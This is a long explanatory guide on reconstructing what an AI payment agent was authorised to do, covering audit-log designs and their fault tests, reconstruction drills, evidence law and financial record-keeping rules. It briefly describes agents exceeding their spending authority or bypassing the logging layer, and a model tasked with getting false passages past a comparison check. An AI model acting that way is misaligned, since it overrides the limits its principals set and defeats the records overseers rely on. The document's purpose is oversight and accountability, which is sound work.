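Shaw ran the system 70 times, either without a fault or with one of 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or a full disk. The agents' side kept its own list of the decisions it received. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and all of those decisions were in the chain. Shaw then set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, and crashed it in five more runs. Seven decisions that the agents' side had received were missing from the chains, yet every chain still passed verification.

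The guarantee slows decisions. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of the answers arrived within half a second. Beshane measured a similar effect on a different system, which handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it waited for the disk to save each record. Both tests ran on a single computer, so the figures are only a rough guide. Even so, 58 decisions a second is far more than an agent that pays suppliers needs.

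The stronger objection is that a logging fault stops the business. When Shaw crashed the database, about 90% of the strict requests sent during the outage got no decision. Normal service typically returned within a second of the repair, but a real repair could take hours. Suppliers with valid invoices would go unpaid in the meantime.

Oathpost's other setting, the default, saves a gap marker on the agent's machine and then lets the call run. The marker records that the call ran without a decision, so an investigator can see the gap but can't tell what the decision would have been. A company that never changes the setting doesn't get the stricter guarantee.

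For payments, it makes sense to fail closed and let the treasurer pay urgent invoices directly through the bank, which keeps its own record. For harmless lookups, a gap marker is probably enough.

A record of permission also doesn't show that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, the chain contained 287 requests for which the agent's side never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline at which the agent's software would have given up. An investigator who counted every "allow" as a payment would include payments that never happened. The bank statement also shows which payments were made. The tests assumed that the operator was honest and that every call went through Oathpost, so they don't show what happens if an agent bypasses it.

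### Package a run for an outside checker

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages an agent's whole run as evidence. The software collects model calls, tool calls and other events in one file, signs it, gets a trusted timestamp and adds the file to a Merkle log. If it removes a password or other secret, it adds a signed statement recording the removal. An outsider should be able to check the package with ordinary tools, without installing NovaFabric.

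NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. It captured every expected model call, and every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But across ten scenarios, the packages contained on average only 65% of the types of evidence they should have had, because NovaFabric doesn't yet capture some kinds of events. When the software replayed ten runs that used tools, only two finished. No independent party has yet tried to check a package, and whoever holds the signing key can sign a false one without being detected.

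The two systems also handle faults differently. According to Shaw, NovaFabric drops events rather than delay the agent when it can't reach the server that collects them. Its packages are more useful for explaining what an agent did over a long task, and easier to share outside the company. Oathpost's records are better for establishing whether the system allowed a payment, because the decision must be on disk before the money can leave. This comparison doesn't establish whether a court would admit either system's records.

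### Run a reconstruction drill

A company can find out whether its records are good enough by reconstructing events to which it already knows the answers. Zhao outlines such a test but hasn't run it. It starts with known violations and complete records, then removes fields, entries or the independent record, and re-signs the shortened log. A company could run the drill like this:

1. In a test copy of the payment system, one person makes a series of permission changes and payments and keeps a private list of them.
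2. A program computes the correct limit at chosen moments from that list. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models keep track of grants and revocations, gets its answers in a similar way.
3. The same person damages some of the records and leaves others intact.
4. A colleague who has seen only the resulting records states the limit at each moment and gives a verdict on each payment.

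Suppose the limit is £10,000 from 09:00, the treasurer cuts it to £5,000 from 11:00, and the agent pays £7,000 at 11:05. The colleague has to say whether the treasurer's decisions permitted the payment.

| Records the colleague receives | Right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Everything intact | Not permitted |
| No entry for the cut in the log, but a complete set of numbered forms | Not permitted |
| The cut entered with a start of 12:00, but the form says 11:00 | Not permitted |
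| No entry for the cut, no forms, and a re-signed log with fewer entries than the auditor's checkpoint | Undetermined |
| No log from 10:00 to 12:00 and no forms | Undetermined |

The drill also needs intact cases in which the payment was permitted, since a colleague who expects damage may see it where there is none. False entries matter as much as missing ones, but no check on a record alone can show that its contents are true. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) put a single defect into each of 164 versions of three invented decision records. An automatic format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others.

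The company should count right, wrong and undetermined answers separately. It should then split the undetermined answers into those where the records couldn't settle the question and those where the colleague missed something. Suppose the records can settle 12 of 20 questions. A colleague who answers "undetermined" every time accuses nobody falsely and is right about the other eight, but is no help in a dispute. The company should split the wrong answers too, because someone could lose their job over a false "not permitted", while a false "permitted" hides a breach. Zhao would also record how long each check takes.

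Someone outside the team that built the logging should choose what damage to test for, because the builders will tend to choose problems they have already solved. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and had it try to get 100 false passages through the comparison. The comparison caught all 65 passages with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. In a payments log, the equivalent would be a genuine approval copied onto a second payment.

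## Prepare the reconstruction as evidence for a court

A court may not accept a correct reconstruction, because courts separate several questions that engineers tend to treat as one. An item is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is, such as an export of the permissions database made on 4 March. It is admissible if the court may consider it at all. Its weight is how far it persuades the court. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves a question open.

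A court has to decide a case even when the records leave a fact undetermined. If the case depends on whether payment B came before the clerk's entry, and nobody can establish the order, the party with the burden of proof loses. An investigator should therefore find out which party that is before deciding which gaps in the records are worth the effort of closing.

### Log entries in US federal courts

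Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party authenticates an item by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. This is a low standard. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party meet it by describing the process or system that produced the record and showing that the process or system produces an accurate result. For example, an engineer could explain when the payment gateway writes a log entry, where each field comes from and how the gateway sets its clock.

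Since December 2017, a company has been able to do much of this in writing. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate records. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that copied data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The company must give the other side notice and let it inspect the records and certificates.

Neither certificate proves that the contents are correct. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that Rule 902(13) "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability". If the clerk typed the wrong start time, a certified copy of the database will contain the same mistake.

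Some entries may also be hearsay, which is a statement that a person made outside court and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. US courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. They generally don't treat entries the gateway generates by itself as hearsay, because the gateway isn't a person. The clerk's entry needs an exception if the company offers it to prove that the treasurer had cut the limit, but not if the company offers it only to show what the database held at 14:12:20, because then it doesn't matter whether the entry was correct.

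Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records, will often apply. Somebody with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The company must have kept it in the course of its regular business and must make such records as a regular practice. The person who keeps the records, another qualified witness or a certificate must establish this. The court can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. A manager's backdated "correction" with no supporting document is open to that objection. The company can support the honest correction on 4 March with the treasurer's form.

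| Item | What the company wants to prove | Likely route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway's log entry | The gateway let £7,000 through | Testimony under 901(b)(9) or a 902(13) certificate |
| Clerk's entry | The database held a £5,000 limit | The same |
| Clerk's entry | The treasurer had cut the limit | The same, plus 803(6) |
| Exported copy of the database | The copy matches the original | 902(14) certificate |
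| Treasurer's form | The cut started at 15:00:00 | A witness who can identify the form, which is an instruction and generally not hearsay |
| Reconstruction | Payment B was within the treasurer's limit | Usually an expert witness under Rule 702 |

### The reconstruction is an inference

An investigator has to infer that payment B was permitted, because no row in the database records this. The inference involves choosing a sense of "permitted", selecting rows, ordering events and applying rules to them. The business-records exception is unlikely to cover the result, because courts usually refuse to treat a report written for a lawsuit as a routine record.

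If the reconstruction only lists or adds up entries too numerous to examine in court, a party can offer it as a summary under Rule 1006, provided the other side can inspect the originals. The company will normally need an expert under Rule 702 to work out an order from clock error bounds or to decide that the entry on 4 March revises the clerk's entry, because both take specialised knowledge. The company must show that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

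Judges may consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it gives wrong answers. A company that has run reconstruction drills can report how often they produced wrong answers. It should also give the other side's expert the program and its input files, so the expert can rerun it with one assumption changed. If the expert moves the start of the cut from 15:00:00 to 14:10:00 and payment B becomes "not permitted", both sides can see that they disagree about the form, not the software.

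The investigator should keep the original exports untouched, work on copies and mark every computed value. Otherwise a mistake in a computed limit could lead the judge to doubt the recorded amounts as well.

### When an AI model does the reconstruction

A company might give the logs to an AI assistant and ask whether the agent's action was permitted. Experts who rely on AI tools already have to show that the tools are reliable. But *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports that law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds a gap in the rules for other witnesses. In his example, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. A payments clerk might similarly tell a jury that a chatbot had found payment B within the limit.

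Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal.

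Its redraft covers only the products of artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would usually have to provide an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

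The committee scheduled a symposium for October to examine whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, investigators have to work with the existing rules.

The redraft is still a useful guide to what may worry a judge. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which could include a payment gateway. A plain record that the gateway allowed a payment probably wouldn't count as expert testimony, but an AI assistant's opinion that the payment was authorised probably would. Under the draft note, courts should look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce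 its output. The note also says that a process nobody can explain should usually fail, though studies showing a low error rate may be enough for it to pass. It seems safer to use a model only to search for relevant records, and to compute the limits with a conventional program whose rules people can read.

The committee is also keeping a draft rule on AI fakes in reserve. Under that rule, if the other side claimed that AI had fabricated the treasurer's form, the other side would first have to produce evidence. The company would then have to show that the form was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) normally sets. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported having dealt with deepfakes.

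### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Criminal courts used to apply almost the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The party also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to believe improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

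Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption has applied since 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If somebody shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the record must prove that the software was working. But evidence of a fault is usually inside the system, which that party often controls.

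In the Post Office scandal, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who run local branches, after the Post Office prosecuted them over shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system. The High Court (Mr Justice Fraser) found in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters, that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

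He also found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that supplied and supported Horizon, could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this. Some Fujitsu staff had privileged access to the central database, and until July 2015 the access logs recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did in between. An investigator can use such a log to establish that somebody had the opportunity to change an account, but not whether they did.

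The same gap could ruin a reconstruction of payment B. Suppose a log shows that a database administrator was connected from 14:11 to 14:13 on 3 March. Without a record of the administrator's commands, nobody can rule out that the administrator changed the limit and then restored it. The company should list everyone who could edit the permission table outside the normal software and keep a log of their commands where they can't alter it.

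In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the subpostmasters' barristers (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) stress the importance of a realistic case supported by careful factual and expert evidence. A witness for the payments company shouldn't say that nobody can change the log if company policy merely forbids it.

It isn't clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that its author, a journalist, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone cited the presumption. Critics reply that it effectively reverses the burden of proof, because defendants have to show that the computer was wrong.

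In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails. The reform would therefore cover the gateway's decision on payment B but not an email from the treasurer. The clerk's entry is harder to classify. A person typed it, but the ministry's examples of generated evidence include automated reports based on records that people enter.

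Reform has since moved slowly. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Ministers in successive governments had resisted such changes because, as one put it, almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. On 10 March, peers discussed a more limited government plan and asked the minister to follow it up in the criminal and civil procedure rules. One complained that the plan left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The bill became law on 29 April.

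A company going to court in England should therefore check the current procedure rules and prepare to prove that its system worked, even if the presumption favours it. An earlier amendment from Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, gives a good list of what to collect, including the system's operating rules, protections against unauthorised access, steps taken to fix errors, and any independent audits. The amendment did not become law, but a judge could reasonably ask about any of these.

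### What EU law presumes about timestamps and ledgers

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic identification and trust services, makes "qualified" records, meaning those from supervised providers, easier to rely on in court. Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it is unaltered. Under Article 45k, added in 2024, they presume that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order.

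Courts can't reject timestamps or ledgers merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but a party offering unqualified ones has to prove what the court would presume about qualified ones. A company's own hash-chained log isn't a qualified ledger just because its hashes match.

| Record in the running case | What the court presumes | What remains to be proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasurer's form with a qualified timestamp of 14:05:00 | The time is accurate and the file is unaltered | Who signed it, whether the signer could set limits, and whether another form exists |
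| Qualified ledger of permission changes and payments | The records are unaltered and in the right order | Whether the entries are true, whether any are missing, and which limit the gateway used |

As with any log, a qualified ledger may list records in a different order from the events they describe. The presumption also concerns when a record was made, not when a permission applied, so an unaltered record can still contain a false start time for the permission.

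### Who must prove that a payment was authorised

For most UK customers, regulation 75 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 puts the burden of proof on the bank or other payment provider when a customer denies authorising a payment. The provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and entered in its accounts, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected the payment.

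The regulation adds that a record showing that someone used a payment instrument, such as a card or a set of online banking credentials, isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. The record would look the same if a thief had used the credentials, or if an AI agent had used them after exhausting its user's £100 monthly budget. To show that a purchase was within that budget, the provider would need the terms the user accepted and the total spent before the purchase. As with the rules on withdrawing consent, businesses larger than micro-enterprises can agree to give up this protection.

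In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, also puts the burden of proof on the bank when a consumer's liability is disputed. The bank must show either that the consumer authorised the transfer or that the conditions for holding the consumer liable are met. If the consumer gave someone access and hadn't yet told the bank that the access had ended, proof that the consumer handed over the credentials may matter more than proof of what the consumer allowed them to do.

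Records of credentials count for more against US businesses. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank can hold a business to a payment order that nobody authorised if their agreed security procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and the business's restrictions on payment orders.

The business can still avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with its payments nor from anyone who obtained access through a source it controlled. Proving this would be very difficult for a company that gave its own agent the credentials.

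### Must a record carry the legal category?

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, tries to state in general terms when a record can answer a legal question. A record E answers a question D if some procedure f can reliably compute the true answer from it:

f(E) = the truth value of D

Janssen's argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. Janssen argues that the record must contain both a typing, which maps recorded events to a legal category, and the relation on which the answer depends. For delegated authority, that relation is the link between the action and a grant that was in scope, unrevoked and valid when the agent acted.

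Suppose the only record of payment B reads "£7,000, allowed, 14:12:20". The record would be the same whether the treasurer's limit at that time was £10,000 or £5,000, so no procedure can determine from this line alone whether the payment was within the limit, even if the line is hashed or signed. Zhao makes the same sound argument about missing grants, as do Mishra and Sharad about missing delegations.

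Janssen claims only that a record needs these two things. A record that has both can still be incomplete or false, since the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness".

The criterion is close to true by definition. Janssen's proof assumes a bare log that lacks the fact each question depends on, so the log is bound to fail. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain what it requires, and has planned an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions. The first would have a plain action log, the second would also have a graph showing where information came from, and the third would have both typing and relations. If the panel with the plain log did as well on relational questions as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July, Janssen had not recruited the panels. Even a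 clear difference between them would be partly due to the experiment's design, because one panel would lack facts that another had.

For disputes about permission, the relation between a payment and the grant it used seems more important than the payment's legal category. An investigator can't recover that relation later if nobody recorded it. But anyone can compare £7,000 with a limit without a field that reads "payment in excess of authority". Such a label could mislead, because the company that writes it may be a party to the dispute, and because payment B was permitted in some senses and not in others. Janssen accepts a "functionally equivalent form" of typing, so a log with amounts, payees and versioned definitions might qualify. On that generous reading, the typing requirement adds little beyond recording the relevant facts.

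Courts also need less certainty than Janssen's definition requires. A civil court has to decide only what is more likely than not, and it can consider a bare log together with the treasurer's form and testimony. A log that is insufficient by itself may therefore still help to prove what the agent was permitted to do. This makes the definition more useful for designing records than for attacking them in court.

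### What to put in the report

An expert for the other side should be able to repeat the investigator's work from the report and its attachments. The table shows what the report should contain, using payment B as an example. The example assumes that the company has the gateway's synchronisation log from 3 March.

| Part | What to include | Payment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The action, the sense of "permitted" and who must prove what | Was £7,000 within the limit the treasurer had granted? |
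| Sources and custodians | Who wrote, kept and could change each record, when the investigator obtained it, and the hash of the copy | Treasurer's form, database export, gateway log, bank statement |
| Both time axes | When each limit applied and when somebody recorded it | £5,000 on record at the time of payment, corrected the next day to £10,000 until 15:00:00 |
| Clock bounds | The largest error of each clock, the evidence for it, and any events too close to order | Database within 10 seconds and gateway within 3.8, so the clerk's entry came before the payment |
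| Method | The rules for selecting and ordering records, the software version, the assumptions and any test results | The correction replaces the clerk's entry, and the start time on the form governs |
| Gaps | Missing periods, refused requests for records and unlogged privileged access | No copy of the text the model received |
| Alternative answers | Other findings the evidence allows, and what would decide between them | Not permitted if the form's start time was really 14:10:00 |

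The investigator should attach the original records separately from the computed results and say which records the company selected. If the company supplied only the March entries, for example, the other side needs to know that nobody searched the February entries for an earlier revocation.

Alternative answers may feel like a concession, but English civil courts require experts to summarise the range of opinion where one exists and give reasons for their own. For payment B, the investigator could write:

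> In my opinion, payment B was within the £10,000 limit the treasurer had granted. The database showed £5,000 at the time because a clerk had entered the wrong start time. My opinion depends on reading the time on the signed form as 15:00:00. If the correct reading is 14:10:00, the payment exceeded the limit by £2,000. I have not seen the text the model received, so I give no opinion on what limit the agent had been told.

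## Meet financial supervisors' record-keeping rules

A financial supervisor can ask for an agent's records at any time, while a court sees them only if somebody sues. Before AI agents were trading or paying for anyone, securities rules in the US and the EU already required firms to reconstruct altered records. These rules cover brokers and investment firms, including those that let an agent act for clients, but not the company in the running case, which only pays its suppliers.

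### US brokers must be able to re-create an altered record

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how brokers preserve the records they have to keep. For years, brokers that kept them electronically had to use write-once storage, where nobody can overwrite or erase anything. In October 2022 the SEC added a second option. A broker may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a "complete time-stamped audit trail" containing:

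- every modification and deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record
- the identity of the individual responsible, if applicable
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to permit "re-creation of the original record"

This is close to event sourcing for a single record. If a broker kept its agents' limits in such a system, the trail would preserve the clerk's £5,000 entry after the correction, along with the times of both changes and the names of the staff who made them. An examiner could recover what the database showed when payment B went out. But the only time the rule requires the system to log is when somebody changed the record (transaction time), not when the limit applied.

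The words "if applicable" also leave a gap, because there may be no individual to name when software changes a record by itself. A broker whose agents can edit permissions should still record the identity and delegation of the agent that made the change.

Rule 17a-4 covers only the records that SEC rules require, and a table of an agent's limits may not be one of them. The rule does require brokers to keep powers of attorney and other "evidence of the granting of any discretionary authority" over an account for at least three years. If a customer who is a natural person gives a broker discretion to trade, the companion Rule 17a-3 requires dated signatures from the customer and from "each natural person to whom discretionary authority was granted". An AI agent isn't a natural person, so it can't be one of the signatories. If an employee with discretion over an account lets an agent use it,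 the file will show the customer's grant to the employee, but not necessarily the employee's delegation to the agent.

### EU firms must show what a record said before its correction

Article 72 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, part of the EU's MiFID II rules for investment firms, requires records from which the supervisor can "reconstitute each key stage of the processing of each transaction". Any corrections and "the contents of the records prior to such corrections" must also be easy to find.

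The second requirement rules out an ordinary permission table, but it doesn't clearly require a bitemporal one. A firm that kept both the £5,000 entry and its replacement, but didn't record when the change was made, could argue that it had complied, even though nobody could then establish which limit was on record at 18:00 on 3 March.

The regulation doesn't specify whether an authority check is a "key stage". It seems sensible to treat it as one for an agent's trade, because the firm can't otherwise explain why its system allowed the order.

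The same regulation does require one record of authority that resembles a grant. When a firm manages a client's portfolio, their written agreement must state which types of instruments and transactions the firm may use and which are prohibited. The firm must keep the agreement for at least as long as the client relationship lasts. An investigator can use it to establish what the client allowed the firm to do, but it won't show the limits the firm set for its own agent, which may have been much narrower.

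### Algorithmic traders must record who approved a change

RTS 6, the EU standard on algorithmic trading, covers trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. That description fits many AI trading agents. For each material change to the trading software, the firm must be able to determine when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what the change was.

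The approver's name is a useful addition to what the SEC rule requires, because it lets an investigator check whether the person who widened an agent's limits had the power to do so. A replay also requires the old code, not just a description of the change. An entry reading "order-size check updated" shows that the check changed on a certain day, but not whether the old check would have blocked an order.

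A firm can also change an agent's authority without changing its software. RTS 6 requires limits on the value and volume of orders, and it requires firms to block orders from a trader they know has no permission to trade the instrument. If risk staff lower a value limit in a settings table, the firm should record the change and who approved it, even though it could argue that the software is the same and no change record is needed. It should do the same for a new prompt or a model that its provider has updated, since any of these changes can alter what the agent does or is allowed to do.

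RTS 6 deals with authority more directly in its rule on blocked orders. A firm may send an order its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. This is much like the recorded, single-use approval that let the treasurer release a blocked payment.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders across firms

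A single firm's records can't show what happened to an order after it left the firm. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, the SEC required exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report when they originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The system links these reports so a regulator can follow one order through several firms. It has its own limits on how inaccurate clocks may be.

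The trail records the events in an order's life, along with a little information about authority. The SEC's rule defines a customer to include anyone from whom the broker "is authorized to accept trading instructions" for the account. A regulator may therefore learn that an adviser could give instructions, but not that the adviser was limited to trades below a certain size or that an agent placed the order on the adviser's behalf.

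Brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020, and its scope and funding have been in dispute since. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting many individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's order on how the industry should share the costs. Without the names, a regulator has to ask the broker who a customer is, so the broker's own record of who could give instructions matters more.

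| Rule | Recovers earlier entries? | Shows when a permission applied? | Main gap for an agent's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes, with the time of each change | Not required | Covers only records that other rules require |
| MiFID II, Article 72 | Yes, but the time of the correction isn't specified | Not required | "Key stage" may not include the authority check |
| RTS 6 | Describes each software change | Shows when new software took effect, if the firm records it | Changes to limits may not count as software changes |
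| Consolidated Audit Trail | Yes, for changes to an order | No | Limits and delegations are outside its scope |

All four rules are binding on the firms they cover, but a firm could comply with every one that applies to it and still be unable to say what its agent was permitted to do.

### What the FCA expects when a customer sends an agent

The FCA addressed agents directly on 24 November 2026, in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms should prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, this means working out how to establish four things:

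- whether an agent, and not the customer in person, is contacting the firm
- which consents the customer has given
- what the agent may do
- where the customer can turn for help after a mistake

Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

The second and third items are the questions an investigator asks after a dispute, but the firm has to answer them while the agent waits. Keeping only the result would waste the information the firm used to reach it. A bank that checks a customer's mandate before paying should store a decision snapshot that includes the mandate's version and limits.

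The records a firm needs depend on how the customer gave permission. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that separate FCA guidance for consumers describes several approaches, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. If the customer approves each transaction, the firm needs a record of each approval, showing the payee and amount the customer saw. If the customer sets limits in advance, the firm needs a record of the limits in force at the time of the payment and the total already spent.

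The FCA also expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. Albu reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if a supplier built the system. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) also says that a regulated firm keeps its obligations. A bank therefore can't answer a supervisor by saying that the permission history belongs to its software supplier. It needs a contractual right to obtain that history, and it should test that right before a dispute.

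A technology company whose agent only presents information may need no FCA authorisation, but giving the agent the power to move money or arrange credit can change that. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, notes that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation. A dispute may therefore require reconstructing what the product could do on the day, as well as what the user had permitted. If a provider added payments in April, the rules that apply to that version might not have applied to the March one. The provider should keep dated records of each new function as well as of each user's grants.

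These expectations are about how to apply existing law, and they get their force from it. The most important rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, inform customers properly and help them reach their financial goals. The duty doesn't mention policy versions or delegation identifiers, but a firm that couldn't explain why its system had accepted an agent's payment would find it hard to show that it had met the duty.

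### Examples of good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. It applies to firms' use of AI generally. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins advises companies to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to show evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

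*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A limit protects consumers only if the system enforces it. To show that the system did so, the firm needs records of both the limit and the check against it.

Lawyers warn that the FCA will follow up with supervision and enforcement after detecting failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. That figure covers failings in AI use generally, so it doesn't show how many firms have poor records of what their agents were allowed to do.

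Another FCA review, on advanced AI and cyber security, mentions permissions explicitly. Its examples of guardrails include restricting what a model is permitted to do, having a person approve riskier actions, and controlling which sensitive systems and data the model can reach. The review introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

### The Mills Review asks who authorised the agent

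The most detailed official discussion of agents' authority in UK finance is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which is so far only a set of recommendations. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior FCA official, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review concludes that firms need a verifiable answer to who authorised an agent and what authority it has. The challenge is to show that an agent's action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority".

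Each part of that phrase needs its own evidence. To show that a delegation was valid, a firm needs a record of who gave it and proof that the person had the authority to do so. To show that it was live, the firm needs a complete history up to the moment the agent acted, with no revocation or expiry before then. To show that it was properly scoped, the firm needs the terms in force at that moment and a record of the action to compare with them.

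Existing arrangements are designed for a person who is present. Open banking lets customers share account data and start payments through other companies. Each consent has a time limit and a scope, and the customer can revoke it. But Mills points out that a person has to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that may act days or weeks later across several firms. The UK also has no standard way to delegate authority to an agent across a wide range of financial actions.

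The UK also doesn't define an agent's identity or keep a register of companies that operate agents. An agent that asks a firm for a payment has no verified identity, so the firm can't distinguish it from an impersonator. Companies are developing their own methods, some for online shopping and payments and others for staff and software inside businesses. Mills warns that these methods don't work together and that revocation differs between platforms. If a customer withdraws an agent's authority on one platform, another may still accept the agent. An investigator would need to know when each platform received the withdrawal.

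Mills wants both regulators and consumers to be able to find out "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard turns this into a list of what firms' audit systems will need to record:

- the customer's identity and the agent's identity
- the mandate in force at the time
- the data the agent relied on, and the instructions or reasoning it followed
- the action, the result, and any challenge or escalation

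This list is closer to a usable specification than the binding rules are, because it includes the mandate and ties it to a specific moment. However, the list is the law firm's reading and does not appear in the review's annex on agents. It also doesn't specify which version counts if someone later corrects the mandate, so a firm that adopts the list should keep mandates in a bitemporal table.

The Mills review doesn't recommend new rules specific to AI, and the FCA's board and executive will decide which of its recommendations to follow. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) quotes the review's warning that a useful answer is not enough if its basis "cannot be reconstructed". It also describes pressure on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. As agents make more decisions, it may become harder to identify the responsible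 person and for that person to show meaningful control. A log that names the approver of each permission change would help with both.

### FINRA, US bank regulators and Singapore

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which warned about agents exceeding their authority, also suggests that brokers consider measures such as tracking agents' actions and decisions, restricting what agents can do, and deciding where a person should be involved. For generative AI more broadly, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking "which model version was used and when". Prompt logs could supply the text the model received, which is missing from the records for payment B. The report creates no new legal requirements, but brokers must still follow the record-keeping rules whatever technology they use.

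In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking US banks to keep an inventory of their models and document them in enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. These documents help explain why a system behaved as it did, but they are a poor record of what it was permitted to do at a given time, because a bank can change an agent's limit without changing the model. The US banking agencies confirmed in a 2021 rule that supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law.

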